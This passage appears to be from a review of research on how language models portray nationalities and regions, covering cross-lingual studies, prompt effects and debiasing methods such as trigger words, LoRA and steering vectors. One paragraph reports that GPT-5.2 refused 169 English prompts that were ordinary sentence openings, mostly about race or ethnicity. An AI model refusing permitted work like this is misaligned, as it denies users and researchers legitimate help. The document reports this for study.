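Language models may describe the same people differently in different languages, partly because they learned from different texts. For one test sentence, Köksal and colleagues found that a Turkish model scored Turks at +0.16 and Greeks at −0.17, while a Dutch model scored Turks at −0.40 and Greeks at +0.40. In a single model, GPT-3.5, the rankings of nationalities in Chinese and English were almost uncorrelated.

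*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete 4,900 sentences, in English and in Swahili, about social groups defined by nationality, race, religion, age and five other characteristics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each completion by whether it contained a stereotype and whether its sentiment was positive, neutral or negative.

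Both models produced stereotypes about equally often in the two languages, but Gemini's differed in tone. The table covers only the completions the judge considered stereotyped.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 28.1% | 13.6% |
| Neutral | 19.8% | 40.1% |
| Negative (the remainder) | 52.1% | 46.3% |

Gemini's positive-sentiment rate fell by half in Swahili, but its negative rate fell too, so whether the model seems harsher in Swahili depends on which rate one looks at. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model writes more blandly in a language it handles less well.

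The judge's errors may explain part of the shift. On a separate set of social media posts, its accuracy at recognising sources of stress fell from 90% in English to 82% in a Swahili translation, and a judge that misses tone might label more texts neutral. However, the same judge found a much smaller shift for GPT-5.2, so its weakness in Swahili is unlikely to explain the whole shift. Machine translation also introduced errors into the Swahili prompts.

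GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. More than 60% of these refusals involved race or ethnicity, although the prompts were ordinary sentence openings. A study that discarded refusals would therefore compare slightly different sets of groups in the two languages.

The study compares languages rather than regions, but it shows that prompting in a local language can change what the model writes as well as how the scorer rates it. Having the model write about every country in each language would separate the effect of the language from that of the country.

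### Roles and locations in the prompt

Details about the user can matter more than the language. In *BIPOLAR*, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) had five models from 2023 and 2024 rate the sentiment of statements about the war in Ukraine from 0 to 100. Each statement had two versions, one about Russia and one about Ukraine. All five gave the versions about Ukraine higher average scores, for both favourable and unfavourable statements.

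Translating the statements into Russian or Ukrainian changed the scores only slightly. Telling the model to answer as a citizen of either country had a stronger effect. When told to answer as Ukrainian citizens, all the models gave much lower scores to favourable statements about Russia. Adding a neutral summary of the war lowered scores for both countries in almost every case, so even background information can change the measured tone.

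These results do not contradict the Swahili study. Filip and colleagues translated only the statement and asked models to give it a numerical score, while Gemini had to write in Swahili. Their results are therefore better evidence about LLM judges than about what models write.

Including a user's location in the prompt can affect replies to requests that have nothing to do with places. Col and Chan found that Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the user's country in 0.04% of replies when the prompt gave no location. The figure rose to 31.7% when the country appeared in both the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) and a user profile. The prompt's format also had an effect, since replacing the country with the word "Unknown" still produced references to a place, including the literal "Unknown", in up to 2.9% of replies.

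The study did not score tone, but if a model associates a country with hardship, a location in a hidden profile could bring that association into a story even when the prompt names no place. A researcher who tests the model without a profile would miss this effect. Col and Chan found no significant relationship between a country's GDP per person and how often the models mentioned it, so the effect might not fall mainly on poorer countries.

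### Positive trigger words

The simplest remedy is to add a favourable word to the prompt. Venkit and colleagues put "hopeful" and "hardworking" before each nationality, as in "The hopeful Libyan people are". They then used GPT-2 to generate another hundred stories per country and scored the stories with VADER, as before.

| Group | By income: before | By income: after | By internet users: before | By internet users: after |
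|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.254 | 0.449 | 0.495 | 0.351 |
| Upper-middle | 0.178 | 0.358 | 0.256 | 0.326 |
| Lower-middle | 0.183 | 0.421 | 0.241 | 0.422 |
| Low | 0.089 | 0.376 | 0.176 | 0.400 |

With the trigger words, the gap between high-income and low-income countries fell from 0.165 to 0.073. When countries were grouped by number of internet users, the high group's lead of 0.319 became a lead of 0.049 for the low group. Venkit and colleagues suggest that the trigger words offset an earlier bias in favour of countries with many internet users. But the original average given for the high group, 0.495, conflicts with the country scores, so the apparent fall in that group's average may come from an error.

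With the trigger words, the five countries with the highest original scores averaged 0.612 and the five with the lowest averaged 0.121, a gap of 0.491, down from 1.041. Some of that narrowing would be likely even without the trigger words, because these ten scores were extreme to begin with. Libya's average was still slightly negative.

The study measured only sentiment after the change, so we can't tell whether the stories were about different things. "Hardworking Sudanese people are rebuilding their village after the raid" (an invented example) is a more hopeful opening than one about people fleeing, but it is still about violence. If the scored text included the prompt, the trigger words themselves may also have raised the VADER score. A control prompt such as "The hopeful people are" would show how much the adjective raises the score without a nationality.

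### Asking the model to be fair

In their study of historical disputes, Salnikov and colleagues tested the instruction "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes." In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81.0% of the time without this instruction and 83.3% with it. The share went from 71.4% to 66.7% for GigaChat-Max, from 28.6% to 23.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 31.0% to 35.7% for Qwen2.5 72B.

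Each percentage comes from 42 answers, so GPT-4o-mini's change amounts to one answer and each of the others to two. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that asking for fairness helped, but it is too small to rule out a modest effect. Telling GPT-4o-mini to answer as a "Chinese patriot" had a much larger effect, raising its choice of the Chinese view from 19.0% to 95.2%.

Bladon and Bent had more success with an instruction to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". On the question of who acted more justifiably, Qwen 2.5's preference for China fell from +3.09 to +1.37 in log-odds. That is a 56% reduction, but the corresponding chance of choosing China fell only from 96% to 80%.

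Asking for step-by-step reasoning may not help either. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found that such prompts often worsened nationality bias in languages other than English, where the bias was also greater than in English.

### Changing the data or the model

Nobody has found a reliable way to reduce the gaps by changing the training data, although that seems the obvious remedy if associations form early in pre-training. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their data. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked in the top 10% raised the overall stereotype score by 3.70 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. In a separate test of smaller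 models that changed only the random starting point, scores on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so the 1.85-point drop may be partly noise.

Training a large model repeatedly to test such changes is expensive. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes lowering the cost by using small models to test debiasing during pre-training. A method that works on a small model would still need to be tested on a large one.

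Other researchers adjust a finished model. Czolgowski and Iyasele measured how far each model's answers were from those of 63 groups of survey respondents, then retrained the models on the five groups with the worst match. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the Polish model Bielik, retraining took fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

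Bielik's mismatch fell by 16.8%, and it matched all five groups better. But the groups it matched worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. A regional study could miss a change like this if it reported only the average gap or checked only the countries that the retraining targeted. Col and Chan also tried using LoRA to stop models from mentioning the user's location, but it made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B and made Qwen3-8B mention locations more often.

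Steering vectors change a model's internal activity while it generates text, without retraining it. Researchers compare the activity for contrasting inputs, then use the difference to push the model in the desired direction. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) reports that steering reduced bias more than prompting or fine-tuning did on several general benchmarks. Those benchmarks test social stereotypes, so the method's effect on the tone or content of texts about regions is unknown.

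### How a remedy can improve only the score

A remedy can shrink a sentiment gap just by making a model's texts about every region more positive. Suppose 92% of its texts about region A and 87% of those about region B are positive, and a new instruction adds 2 to the log-odds of a positive text for both regions. The shares rise to about 98.8% and 98.0%, so the gap falls from 5 percentage points to about 0.8.

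| | Region A | Region B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive before | 92.0% | 87.0% | 5.0 points |
| Positive after | 98.8% | 98.0% | 0.8 points |
| Not positive before | 8.0% | 13.0% | 5.0 points |
| Not positive after | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.8 points |

The gap falls by more than four fifths, although the instruction was the same for both regions. Region B still has about 1.7 times as many non-positive texts. Also reporting the gap in log-odds would show this, because the log-odds gap stays at 0.54.

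The themes may not change at all, since a story with a happier ending can contain as much hardship as before. The model may also still choose region A whenever someone asks where people are more intelligent. To detect this, a researcher should measure sentiment, hardship and forced choices before and after the remedy, using the same countries and prompts, and calculate for each measure:

change in gap = (A after − B after) − (A before − B before)

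For GPT-2's trigger words and income groups, sentiment changed by −0.092 (0.073 − 0.165). If the hardship gap had stayed the same, the remedy would have changed the wording more than the portrayal. Readers who don't know which texts came from the treated model could check this directly.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) shows how such a check could be done. It ran five tests on the same four models, covering the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and defined an unbiased result for each test. In one, the models voted on draft resolutions as a given country, and the researchers compared the votes with the real ones. In another, the prompt falsely stated that a veto had blocked a resolution, when no permanent member had voted against it, and asked which country was most likely to have cast the veto.

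Across the tests, the models leaned against China and Russia and in favour of the other three countries, but the size of the effect varied. The models attributed imagined vetoes heavily to Russia, while the differences in headlines were small, so a remedy tested only on headlines would have had little bias to remove. Comparing simulated votes with real ones can also show whether a remedy overcorrects, for example by making the models predict too much Russian support.

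A regional test needs a similar safeguard against overly positive summaries of wars, such as some factual questions whose answers differ between countries. It should also include a dummy instruction of similar length that is unrelated to fairness, because Col and Chan's "Unknown" profiles show that even an uninformative addition to a prompt can change what a model writes.
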